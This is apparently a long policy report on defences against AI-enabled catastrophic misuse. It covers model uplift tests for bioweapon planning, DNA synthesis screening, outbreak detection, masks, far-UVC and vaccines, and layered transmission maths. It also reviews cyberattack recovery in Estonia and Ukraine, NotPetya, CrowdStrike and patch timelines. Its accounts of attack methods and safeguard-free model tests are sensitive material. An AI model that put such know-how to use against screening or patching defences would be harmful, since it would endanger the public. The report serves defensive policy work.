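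In Anthropic's own tests, Claude helped people more with planning than with laboratory work. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) reports that in 2024 the company found no evidence that Claude improved people's performance of basic laboratory procedures. In a later test, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its usual protections scored higher and made fewer serious errors than those with only the internet. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 models may have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Only a doubling would fall within the range that Hong and colleagues estimated, though the tests measured different things.

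The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In January 2026 Amodei thought models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, calls the net effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk relatively limited but says this could change with models designed specifically for biological research, according to enikos.gr's Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis.

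These judgements are compatible. "We cannot rule it out" is a reason for caution when the possible harm is a pandemic, but it does not show that novices can now make a pathogen. Models may also help skilled people. Anthropic said in September that it had stopped several attempts by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons.

### Checks on DNA orders

Executive Functions' *Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall on Bioweapons in the Age of AI* describes a world in which people can design biological weapons with "a laptop and an AI account". An attacker would still need the DNA, and synthesis screening is meant to block orders for it.

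Screening used to be voluntary in the United States, and it often failed. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of a historical pandemic virus. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Industries rarely ask for regulation, but this one did, partly because companies that pay for screening have to compete with companies that don't.

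The White House issued a new policy on synthetic DNA on 5 November, and it takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research may buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, keep records for at least eight years and check orders with screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Suppliers and screeners must also report suspicious orders. Benchtop synthesizers, which print DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, must not run a job unless a verified screener has authorised it, apart from limited offline use. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for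 up to five years.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals are exempt. Suppliers with both exempt and non-exempt customers may decide to screen everyone, but the policy doesn't require it. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier selling to American or foreign customers.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays other concerns that biosecurity experts shared with *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy applies only within the United States and only to new synthesizers. The government encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back or replace the many machines already in use. Endy welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but is unsure whether NIST will get the money it needs. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more optimistic about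 the rest of the world. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers.

Even if DNA screening met its advocates' targets, some dangerous orders could get through. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or benchtop machines would screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those caught a given order, 72% of companies would stop it. An attacker could go to one of the other 28%, so Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies those are. Reporting suspicious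 orders also helps, because an attacker who guesses wrong may come to the attention of the police.

Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want screeners to judge a sequence by its biological function. Screening that only looks for resemblance to known threats could miss a new one designed by an AI system. No screening would stop a government that makes its own DNA. Screening is most valuable against the individuals and small groups who might gain most from AI.

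### Finding an outbreak early

If a pathogen gets out, how long it goes unnoticed affects every later defence. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average, and it takes an average of five days for one infection to lead to the next. The number of new infections then triples every five days. Health authorities who discover the outbreak 15 days earlier face a twenty-seventh as many new infections.

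Doctors notice an outbreak when enough patients have unusual symptoms. Sequencing can give an earlier warning, especially if people are infectious for days before they fall ill. Most wastewater programmes look for particular pathogens, whereas metagenomic sequencing reads a sample of all the genetic material in the sewage. Software then looks for sequences that are growing more common or that show signs of engineering. This can reveal a pathogen nobody has seen before. But any one virus makes up a tiny share of the genetic material, so laboratories have to sequence a great deal of it and may find nothing until many people have been infected.

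Airports are another place to monitor for disease, because travellers carry it between countries. *Early Detection of SARS-CoV-2 Variants Using Traveler-Based Genomic Surveillance at Four US Airports* (Wegrzyn, Appiah and colleagues, 2023) describes a programme that tested volunteers arriving on international flights. It found one Omicron subvariant 43 days before anyone else reported it in the United States. The programme was testing for a known virus, though, so its success is weak evidence of how soon it would detect a new one.

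The Belfer report (2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that America's biological monitoring failed. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose a national system with legal requirements for how much of the country it covers and how quickly it detects a threat. They also want a dedicated multi-year fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. The need for such a proposal suggests that present monitoring is patchy.

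Information is useful only if somebody can act on it. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. But the first test kits the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out were faulty, so for weeks American doctors could test very few people while the virus spread.

### Protecting the people who keep services running

People can use masks and respirators against a pathogen knowing only that it is airborne. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of test particles if it fits tightly. Nurses need this protection, and so do the people who run power stations, water plants and food warehouses. Most of these people kept going to work during COVID-19, when a healthy adult of working age had a small chance of dying from an infection. They might reasonably stay at home during a much deadlier pandemic unless their employers could protect them.

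In March 2020, American health officials said the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Amodei mentions one remedy, a resilience market, in which the government promises in advance to buy equipment at an agreed price in an emergency. Suppliers can then profit from keeping stock and needn't fear that officials will seize it without compensation.

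The effect on a whole population depends on how many people wear masks and how well. Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, randomised 600 villages in Bangladesh and promoted free masks in half of them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9%. The trial tested a promotion campaign using cloth and surgical masks, and most people in the villages still didn't wear them. Employers who supply and fit respirators should get better results with essential workers. A stockpile for those workers is much smaller than one for everybody, but it wouldn't stop the disease spreading among everyone else.

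### Cleaner indoor air

Cleaning indoor air can protect people without their having to remember to do anything. Ventilation replaces the air in a room, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet light inactivates microbes in it. Far-ultraviolet (far-UVC) lamps use a wavelength of around 222 nanometres. Microbes are too small to have a protective layer against this light, but the outer layers of the skin and eye absorb most of it before it reaches living cells, so the lamps could operate while people are in the room.

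Far-UVC performs very well in the laboratory. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which researchers continuously released a test bacterium into a chamber the size of a small room. Ceiling lamps cut the amount in the air by 98.4%. This had the same effect as replacing the air an extra 184 times an hour, compared with only a few times an hour in an ordinary office.

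Cleaning the air in one room reduces infections by a smaller proportion than it reduces airborne pathogens, because people also meet elsewhere and can infect each other at close range. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in Australian homes for older people, using germicidal ultraviolet units based on an older technology than far-UVC. Their main analysis found no clear reduction in respiratory infections, although a secondary analysis suggested a modest one. Far-UVC still needs a trial of this kind in ordinary buildings. Its lamps also produce some ozone, so their effects on indoor air chemistry need attention.

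The technology is still at an early stage. Amodei lists it under research and development, and few public buildings have it. It therefore needs more advance work than the other defences, including installation in each building, although it needs the least cooperation during an emergency.

### Vaccines in 100 days

A vaccine is specific to its target, so work on the final product can't start until somebody has identified the pathogen. Design can then be very quick. Scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. But the first emergency authorisation of a fully tested vaccine, Pfizer and BioNTech's, came 326 days after the genome was published. Most of that time went on trials and preparations for manufacturing.

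The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder of vaccines, wants to cut vaccine development time to 100 days. *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley et al., 2024) estimated that vaccines on that schedule would have prevented about 8.3 million more deaths by the end of 2021 than the actual rollout did. The target only covers getting a vaccine authorised and ready to manufacture at scale, so people would still have to wait for doses.

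Most of the time savings have to come from work done before the outbreak. Researchers can develop and test prototype vaccines for a family of viruses, then adapt one when a new virus in that family appears. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also want major hospitals to keep staff and contracts ready for clinical trials, and companies to commit factories and computing power to a reserve that the government can call on. They model the reserve on a program in which American airlines make aircraft available to the military in emergencies.

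AI could help design vaccines. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in autumn 2026 to speed up research on medicines and vaccines and to stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But design was the fast part in 2020. Trials still take time because participants' immune systems must respond and enough infections must occur to show whether the vaccine works, so better AI alone would not have saved most of the 326 days.

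Vaccines were the most successful defence against COVID-19. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths from the disease in their first year, or 19.8 million based on excess deaths. They protected people much better against death than against infection, especially after new variants appeared. They also reached people very unevenly. By the end of 2021, only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose.

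### How partial defences combine

According to Hindustan Times, RAND warns that no single safeguard can stop someone trying to develop a weapon with AI. The same reasoning applies to defences after a pathogen is released, and the reproduction number, R, can be used to calculate their combined effect.

Suppose each infected person would infect three others if nobody did anything, and that masks cut transmission by 40%, cleaner air by 30% and rapid testing with isolation by another 30%. These percentages are invented for illustration. If the three layers work independently, each one reduces whatever transmission the others leave:

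R = 3 × (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.3) = 3 × 0.294 = 0.88

| Layers in place | R, starting from 3 | R, starting from 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Masks only | 1.80 | 3.60 |
| Masks and cleaner air | 1.26 | 2.52 |
| All three | 0.88 | 1.76 |

All three layers together end the outbreak that starts with an R of 3, but any one or two of them do not. If the pathogen started with an R of 6, defenders would need a fourth layer that cut the remaining transmission by at least 43%.

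Small differences in R lead to very large differences in infections over time. A hundred days is 20 rounds of infection at five days each. If an outbreak starts with 100 infections and R is 0.88, the twentieth round contains about 8 new infections. With R at 1.26 it contains about 10,000, and with R at 1.76 about 8.5 million, ignoring that the virus would begin to run out of people to infect. So an incomplete set of defences may keep an outbreak small until a vaccine arrives, but only if R stays close to 1.

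The calculation assumes that people comply. If only half of them wear masks and the benefit also halves, from 40% to 20%, R rises from 0.88 to 1.18 and the outbreak grows again. Refusal is rarely spread evenly. People who decline masks may also decline tests and vaccines, and may live and work with others who do the same. R can stay well above 1 in such a group even when the national average is below 1.

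The layers may also fail to be independent because they all act in the same places. Suppose a third of transmission happens at home, where nobody wears a mask or installs a special lamp, and isolation comes too late to protect the family. With a starting R of 3, each infected person infects one relative and two other people. To cut total transmission by 40%, masks then have to prevent 60% of the infections outside the home. Cleaner air and testing each have to prevent 45%. Together the three layers leave:

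R = 1 + 2 × 0.40 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 1.24

Each layer tested alone would show the same benefit as before (40%, 30% and 30%), but the combination now fails because the layers all reduce the same infections and leave the others untouched. Researchers therefore can't predict the effect of a package by multiplying the results of separate trials. They need to test the defences together, or at least know where the remaining infections occur.

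For comparison, the original COVID-19 virus had an R of roughly 3 before countermeasures, and the later Delta variant had an estimated R of around 5. New Zealand closed its border in March 2020, imposed a strict lockdown, and had eliminated the virus from the community by June. It also eliminated several later outbreaks. When Delta arrived in August 2021, another strict lockdown failed to eliminate it, and the government stopped trying in October. By then most eligible people had received at least one vaccine dose.

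The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, but none in New Zealand. So a society can be protected against a pandemic it failed to prevent, if its early defences hold until a vaccine is ready. But New Zealand is an island country with few points of entry, and it relied more on border closures and lockdowns than on masks, wastewater monitoring or clean air. Its experience is therefore better evidence for delaying the spread than for any of those technologies. New Zealand might have had less time against a pathogen that spread as fast as the Delta variant from the first day.

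### Deterrence by resilience

The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* is the most detailed recent plan for putting such defences in place. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect better defences to discourage some attackers and also want better attribution of attacks.

Attribution means finding out whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it. The Belfer team wants to turn an existing research programme on detecting signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service. The service would have a reference library of the distinctive traces that laboratories leave, and tools for recognising pathogens designed by AI. Attribution matters most for deterring governments, which have something to lose from retaliation. It would also help health officials, who might prepare differently for a second attack than for a second natural outbreak.

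Much of the proposed deterrent does not exist yet. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for a nationwide monitoring system, a manufacturing reserve, emergency response teams and a national authority for clinical trials. They also want the United States to depend less on China for the ingredients of medicines. A summary of an April workshop by CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports that many experts consider America more vulnerable to biological threats than ever. Attackers can see these weaknesses too, so a strategy of deterring them through strong defences will have little effect until governments build those defences.

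The plan's main recommendations also leave out two things that made a large difference in the calculations above. They include protective equipment but no programme to clean the air in schools, offices or public transport, although such defences would already be running before anyone knew about an attack. They also don't cover how to persuade people to wear masks, isolate or accept a new vaccine. Faster trials and larger factories would deliver doses sooner, but the doses would lower R only if people took them.

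## Have societies kept working under deliberate attack?

Essential services need plans to keep running or recover after an attack, as well as defences to prevent one, because some attacks will succeed and people will still need electricity, money and medical care that day. Estonia, Ukraine and many companies have experienced such attacks. In the cases below, services came back, usually within hours or days, but none of the attacks caused harm on the scale of catastrophic misuse.

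### Measuring a loss of function

Engineers who study earthquakes have a simple way to measure how badly a service suffers. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed it in 2003, and it is now known as the resilience triangle. They plot how well a service is working over time, from 0 to 100%. The line drops when the shock arrives and climbs as people make repairs. The area between the line and 100% is the loss. If Q(t) is the fraction of the service working at time t, the shock comes at t₀ and full service returns at t₁, then:

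loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt, from t₀ to t₁

If the service recovers at a steady rate, the area is a triangle, and the loss is half the depth times the duration. A service that loses 60% of its function and recovers steadily over 10 days loses ½ × 0.6 × 10 = 3 service-days. One that loses 30% and recovers steadily over 4 days loses 0.6 service-days.

Some preparations make the triangle shallower. Redundancy provides a second way of doing the same job, and separating networks limits how much a single break-in can reach. A manual fallback lets staff do part of the work while the computers are down. Other preparations make the triangle shorter. Staff can restore lost data from offline backups instead of recreating it, because an intruder on the network can't wipe those backups along with the originals. Rehearsals reveal problems in advance, such as instructions for rebuilding the computers being stored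 on one of them.

Stockpiles can prevent any loss until they run out. A hospital with three days of generator fuel has power throughout a two-day blackout, but has none for the last two days of a five-day blackout.

The area alone can be misleading. A hospital that has no electricity for six hours loses 0.25 service-days, and so does one that has 5% less electricity than usual for five days. The second hospital can turn off the lights in its car park, but patients in the first may die. Planners also need to know how far each service can fall, and for how long, before people get hurt.

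### Estonia's websites

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots broke out, and on 27 April people began flooding Estonian websites with traffic. At first they used simple commands posted on Russian-language forums. From 30 April they also used botnets (networks of hijacked computers). The attacks lasted until 18 May.

CCD COE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, reconstructed the effects of the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia. On 9 May the attacks shut down as many as 58 sites at once. Online banking at Hansapank, the largest bank, failed for about an hour and a half that day and for two hours the next. Estonians made at least 95% of their bank transactions electronically. The second-largest bank's online service failed for an hour and a half on 15 May, and callers briefly could not reach the emergency number. But the most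 important databases kept working, and the attackers did not target energy or transport.

Defenders added server capacity and blocked much of the traffic from abroad. This kept services available in Estonia but restricted access for customers in other countries. By 15 May, government sites had enough capacity to cope with a botnet of about 85,000 computers.

NATO StratCom COE's *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia* puts the cost in the billions of euros without giving a source. That is hard to believe, because Estonia's economy produced only about €16 billion that year, and CCD COE found that no organisation had published its losses. The paper is more convincing when it concludes that the government's quick response and help from abroad prevented widespread public distrust. However, Lauri Almann, then a senior defence official, told AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists,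 that officials struggled to get their messages out on 28 April.

NATO StratCom COE also thinks the attackers could have done much more damage if they had wanted to. Estonia's recovery is therefore good evidence that a country can recover from disruption, but not that it can recover from sabotage.

### Ukraine's power cuts

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors within half an hour of one another and cut off about 225,000 customers. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) describes how the attackers also tried to slow the repairs by wiping computers, ruining the devices that connected the control system to the substations, and flooding one call centre with calls so that customers couldn't report the outage.

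Field staff went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual control and closed the breakers by hand. This restored power to all customers in three to six hours, according to an early account by SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. SANS praised the staff but warned that utilities with more automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. A manual fallback requires switches that people can operate by hand and staff who remember how, and a utility can lose both when it modernises.

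For customers, the attack was over on the first evening, but E-ISAC and SANS report that the distributors were still running their networks with limited control two months later. A second attack during those months would have hit a weaker system.

The next attack, in December 2016, looked like a smaller version of the first. It cut power in the Kyiv region for just over an hour, according to SecurityWeek. Dragos later concluded that the attackers had probably wanted to do more. They had also tried, and failed, to disable protective relays, which disconnect a power line when the current becomes dangerous. If the relays had been off when engineers hurried to restore power by hand, the surge could have damaged the equipment. If this inference from the malware is right, the attackers planned to exploit the quick manual recovery that had worked so well the year before.

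Ukraine restored power within hours of the 2015 and 2016 cyberattacks on its grid, partly because its equipment was still intact. Replacing damaged equipment would have taken far longer than closing breakers. Since October 2022, Russian missiles and drones have destroyed power stations and transformers across Ukraine, and many Ukrainians have had scheduled blackouts for months at a time.

### One product, many victims

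NotPetya destroyed data on a much larger scale. On 27 June 2017, attackers distributed it through an update to M.E.Doc, a widely used Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments identified the attackers as Russian military. The malware looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the data back. It spread by itself inside each network, using both a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier and passwords it found on infected computers, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones. The White House later estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion.

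The shipping company Maersk needed ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Its chairman said volumes fell by only 20% in that time because staff did the work by hand. By the measure above, Maersk lost between one and two days of shipping, depending on how evenly it recovered. The interruption cost it $250 million to $300 million.

Maersk was also lucky. It kept about 150 copies of the directory that records who may use which systems, but the copies were all connected, and it had made no offline backup. NotPetya wiped every copy it reached. *Wired* reported that a single copy survived, in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it off the network.

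The failure of July 2024 was an accident, but it tested the same dependence on one supplier. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not start up to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. About ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike reported that nearly all its customers' machines were working again. Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights in five days, while other US airlines with the same problem recovered sooner.

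CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. An attacker with CrowdStrike's access could do more damage, since the accident destroyed no data and the company immediately told everyone how to fix it. Automatic updates protect careless customers, but they can spread a failure just as widely as a fix. A supplier can reduce this danger by sending each update to a small share of customers first, as CrowdStrike has since promised to do.

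### Ukraine's records

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required most government data to be stored on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Microsoft reports that one of the first Russian missile strikes hit a government data centre, and that within ten weeks Ukraine had moved many of its most important systems to cloud servers elsewhere in Europe. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices to Poland to speed up the copying, and by the end of the year the company held more than ten petabytes of Ukrainian data, including property and tax records.

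These copies meant that a missile could no longer destroy the only version of a property register, but cyberattacks still interrupted Ukraine's services. In December 2023, attackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator. About 24 million customers lost service, and the failure disrupted air-raid sirens in parts of the Kyiv region. Kyivstar took about eight days to restore everything. A year later, an attack on registers run by the Ministry of Justice put some of them out of use for weeks. Even with a good copy of the data, engineers have to remove the intruder, rebuild the systems and check that nobody has altered the records.

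The table gives rough estimates of the loss for people who depended on each service.

| Event | Service | What users lost | Loss in service-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, May 2007 | Hansapank's online banking | Everything, for 3.5 hours in total | 0.15 |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Electricity for 225,000 customers | Everything, for 3 to 6 hours | 0.13 to 0.25 |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Electricity in the Kyiv region | Everything, for just over an hour | About 0.05 |
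| NotPetya, June 2017 | Maersk's shipping | 20% of volume, over 10 days | 1 to 2 |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Delta's flights | About 7,000 flights, over 5 days | About 1.5 |
| Ukraine, December 2023 | Kyivstar's mobile network | Everything at first, with full recovery after 8 days | Up to 4 |

The losses of a day or more all happened where staff had to repair or rebuild thousands of computers. The Estonian sites only had to outlast the traffic, and the Ukrainian electricians could work around their computers. Preparations that speed up rebuilding, such as offline backups and spare machines, therefore seem especially valuable against attackers who destroy data.

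### Choosing what must not fail

Estonia has drawn on this experience to propose a national strategy. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that a state that tries to defend everything equally will defend nothing well. It proposes that governments list in law the functions their country cannot lose even for an hour, and calls these functions the Minimum Viable State. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, whose officials helped write the proposal, presents it as a contribution to debate, so it isn't yet law.

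A function belongs on the list only if its loss would within minutes or hours directly threaten life, public order, the constitution, the state's authority, the settlement of payments or trust across the nation. It must also have no acceptable degraded mode. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* sorts everything into three tiers:

- The Minimum Viable State can tolerate an interruption of minutes. It includes population registers, the control systems for electricity and water, emergency lines and the central bank's payment system.
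- Regulated essential services, such as tax offices, ports and most of the health service, can run in a degraded form for hours or days.
- The wider economy has to meet basic security standards, and the state accepts that individual businesses will sometimes fail.

For each function in the top tier, the state would record what it depends on, who supplies it and what would replace it. Operators would rehearse the replacement on a published schedule, because the proposal describes a fallback that nobody has used as "a hope". A regulator could force operators to switch from an unsafe system to its fallback, much as an aviation authority can ground aircraft.

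The proposal's best example is from 2017, when researchers found a flaw in the chips of Estonian identity cards and the government suspended the certificates on about 750,000 cards. Public services kept running because Estonians had more than one way to prove who they were online. The proposal would extend this redundancy to signatures and data storage, and keep copies of the most important registers in several clouds or in a friendly country.

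The aim is to make attacks "non-decisive". An attacker may break into a system, but hospitals stay open, payments clear, and the government explains what has happened before rumours spread. Public bodies would have 24 hours to disclose a serious incident. This rule is based on the view that campaigns against democracies mainly try to destroy citizens' trust and use disruption only as a means to do so.

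The list will be hard to keep short. It already covers courts, hospitals, telephone networks and water, and every ministry has a reason to want its own systems on it. Raieste and colleagues call for a realistic cap but don't say how many functions it should allow. The tiers also depend on one another. A hospital in the top tier needs food, clean laundry and oxygen from companies in the lower tiers, so a failure that is tolerable at one supplier may be intolerable if it hits all of them in the same week. The record of dependencies would help reveal such cases only if somebody keeps it up to date.

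### Total defence

The proposal bases its staffing on total defence, the Nordic practice of giving the armed forces, civil authorities, businesses and residents a part in one national plan. Finland keeps reserves of grain, fuel and medicines, organises companies in each essential industry to prepare together, and has shelter space for about 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people. Sweden can require residents aged 16 to 70 to serve in an emergency. In 2024 it sent every household a booklet with advice on managing without help for a week.

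Household supplies, like a hospital's generator fuel, keep people going until services are restored. If most families can manage for a week, emergency workers can concentrate on the people who can't, and engineers have time to make repairs before anyone goes hungry.

The European Commission Joint Research Centre's study *Insights from the exploratory research activity on regions* describes how Estonia has extended total defence to computer networks by combining civilian and military skills. Raieste and colleagues want to plan the whole cyber workforce together, from full-time specialists to reservists and students, and to teach every citizen to recognise fake messages. Reservists matter most during recovery, when an organisation needs far more technicians than it could afford to employ all year.

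Sweden and Finland have not faced an attack that tested all these preparations at once. Their plans are evidence of what a wealthy democracy is willing to do in peacetime, but Ukraine provides better evidence of what works in war.

### Whom does recovery deter?

Quick recovery may also discourage attacks, as Sherwood-Randall and colleagues argue about biological attacks. This is a form of deterrence by denial. The alternative is deterrence by punishment, which can range from summoning an ambassador to a counterattack, according to the online magazine Worldcrunch.

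An attacker has a reason to attack when the expected benefit exceeds the cost of the attack plus the expected punishment. Suppose stopping a country's card payments for a week is worth €10 million to a hostile government, the campaign costs €2 million, and nobody will be punished. The attack is then worthwhile. If the country can restore payments within a day, the benefit might fall to €1 million, which is less than the campaign costs. But if AI then cuts the cost to €200,000, the attack is worthwhile again. Raieste and colleagues believe that AI has already cut the cost of an attempt by orders of magnitude. If they are right, countries have to reduce the attackers' benefit just as fast to keep the same deterrent.

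So far, the evidence that recovery limits the damage from attacks is clearer than the evidence that it deters them. In August 2022 Estonia removed another Soviet monument, a tank in Narva, and attackers again flooded its websites. The government called the attacks the most extensive since 2007 and said that hardly anyone in Estonia had noticed them. Fifteen years of preparation had made this kind of attack almost harmless, but it hadn't stopped attackers from trying. Russia also kept attacking Ukraine after each recovery, although it was by then at war and had other reasons to continue. Attacks that people considered and abandoned go unrecorded, so the deterrent effect could be larger than it appears.

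A government that wants to make its neighbour look incompetent gains little from a power cut that lasts only a few hours. But quick recovery won't deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which succeeds as soon as people die. Defenders against such groups need measures that limit the initial damage, such as mechanical safety valves and relays that no software can override.

### How far the cases carry over

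The attackers who hit three Ukrainian electricity distributors simultaneously in 2015 depended on slow human work. E-ISAC and SANS considered long reconnaissance the attackers' greatest strength and thought they may have spent six months or more inside the companies' networks. If AI did most of the reconnaissance, the same team might be able to prepare attacks on thirty distributors.

The damage from an attack could grow faster than the number of targets, because repair crews are limited. Suppose an attack disconnects 30 equally important substations and crews restore them at an even rate over six hours. The average outage is three hours, so the total loss is 90 substation-hours. If the attack disconnects 300 substations, the same crews need 60 hours, the average outage is 30 hours, and the total loss is 9,000 substation-hours. An attack ten times as large therefore causes a hundred times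 the loss. Countries can avoid this only by adding crews, repairing the most important sites first, or keeping attacks from spreading so widely.

Societies that are short of crews usually turn to outside help. Estonia and Ukraine both received a lot of help from governments and companies whose own systems were working. Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an opinion essay by the retired army officer George Franco, points out that AI-enabled attacks could cause crises in many regions at once, leaving each with little outside help. If the attack came through a large cloud provider, the company that rescued Ukraine's data in 2022 could need help itself.

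Ukraine also had years of practice. Its engineers had dealt with NotPetya and two attacks on the grid before the invasion, while most countries have had no comparable experience. Rehearsals can replace some of that experience, but they don't reveal every dependence. *Small State, Digital Giant* (Huismans, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of Estonia, notes that reliance on digital systems creates new vulnerabilities. A country that has closed its bank branches and retired the staff who could run its substations by hand has lost fallbacks that it may not realize it needs until its computers fail.

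AI may also help defenders recover, for example by rewriting old software or working out what an intruder has changed. It would have helped less in 2024, when technicians had to repair many computers in person. Recovery also depends on making repairs faster than new damage occurs. The Ukrainian electricians had time to finish before the next attack a year later, but they might not have if automation had let the attackers return much sooner.

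## What happens when attacks move faster than defences can be put in place?

Defenders often know how to stop an attack long before every vulnerable system is protected. A software company can finish a patch in June and still have customers in December who haven't installed it. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned business leaders that attackers are getting quicker at exploiting such delays. The agencies' paper, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), says that AI is shrinking the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

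The agencies ask companies to patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace unsupported equipment, and rehearse containing a break-in. They admit none of this advice is new. Their statement contains no measurements, so evidence that defenders are running out of time has to come from other sources.

### Two chains of steps

To close a flaw, defenders have to notice it, decide to act, build a fix, distribute the fix and install it. Attackers have to learn about the flaw, build a working exploit, find vulnerable systems and break in. Suppose attackers have a working exploit on day A and a particular system gets its fix on day D. The exposure window for that system is:

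exposure window = D − A, or zero if the fix comes first

The two chains affect each other, because a published patch also helps attackers find the flaw, and a detailed description helps them more. The makers of Plex, a program for streaming films from a home computer, fixed four flaws in early August 2026. Hacktron reports that attacks began on 17 October, the day after a detailed write-up appeared. Owners had ten weeks to update before the attacks began, and those who did were safe from them.

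In a simple model, organisations take an average of 30 days to install a patch, and the same proportion of the remaining systems gets it each day. The share still unpatched after t days is then e^(−t/30). If a working exploit arrives on day 30, 37% of systems are unpatched, compared with 97% if it arrives on day 1. Cutting the average installation time to one day reduces that 97% to 37%. Only the ratio of the exploit's arrival time to the average installation time matters, so if attackers become thirty times faster, defenders must speed up equally to protect the same share of systems.

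| Average installation time | Exploit arrives | Systems open at that moment | Average exposure per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Day 30 | 37% | 11 days |
| 30 days | Day 1 | 97% | 29 days |
| 1 day | Day 1 | 37% | 9 hours |
| 1 day | 4 days before the patch | 100% | 5 days |

The first and third rows start with the same share of open systems, but most of those in the third row close within a day. This helps a lot against attackers who have to work through their targets one by one, but much less against attackers who can hit every open system in the first hour, which AI makes easier. In the last row, every system stays open for four days, however fast installation is, because there is nothing to install during that time.

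### How fast defenders patch

Real organisations patch at roughly the speed of the slower example. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion records from Qualys, which sells software for finding and fixing flaws. The records cover flaws that CISA lists because attackers are known to have exploited them. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. The 30-day curve would leave 39% open after 28 days.

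However, the curve underestimates how many cases remain unfixed. It falls to 5% by day 90, while the real figure levelled off at about 9%, or some 47 million cases that nobody seems likely to fix soon. An attacker who wants to disrupt essential services may care more about that 9% than about the average.

Verizon, a telecommunications company, also found in its annual report on data breaches that patching had slowed. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38% a year earlier. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted research by attackers, so that surge can't explain the slowdown.

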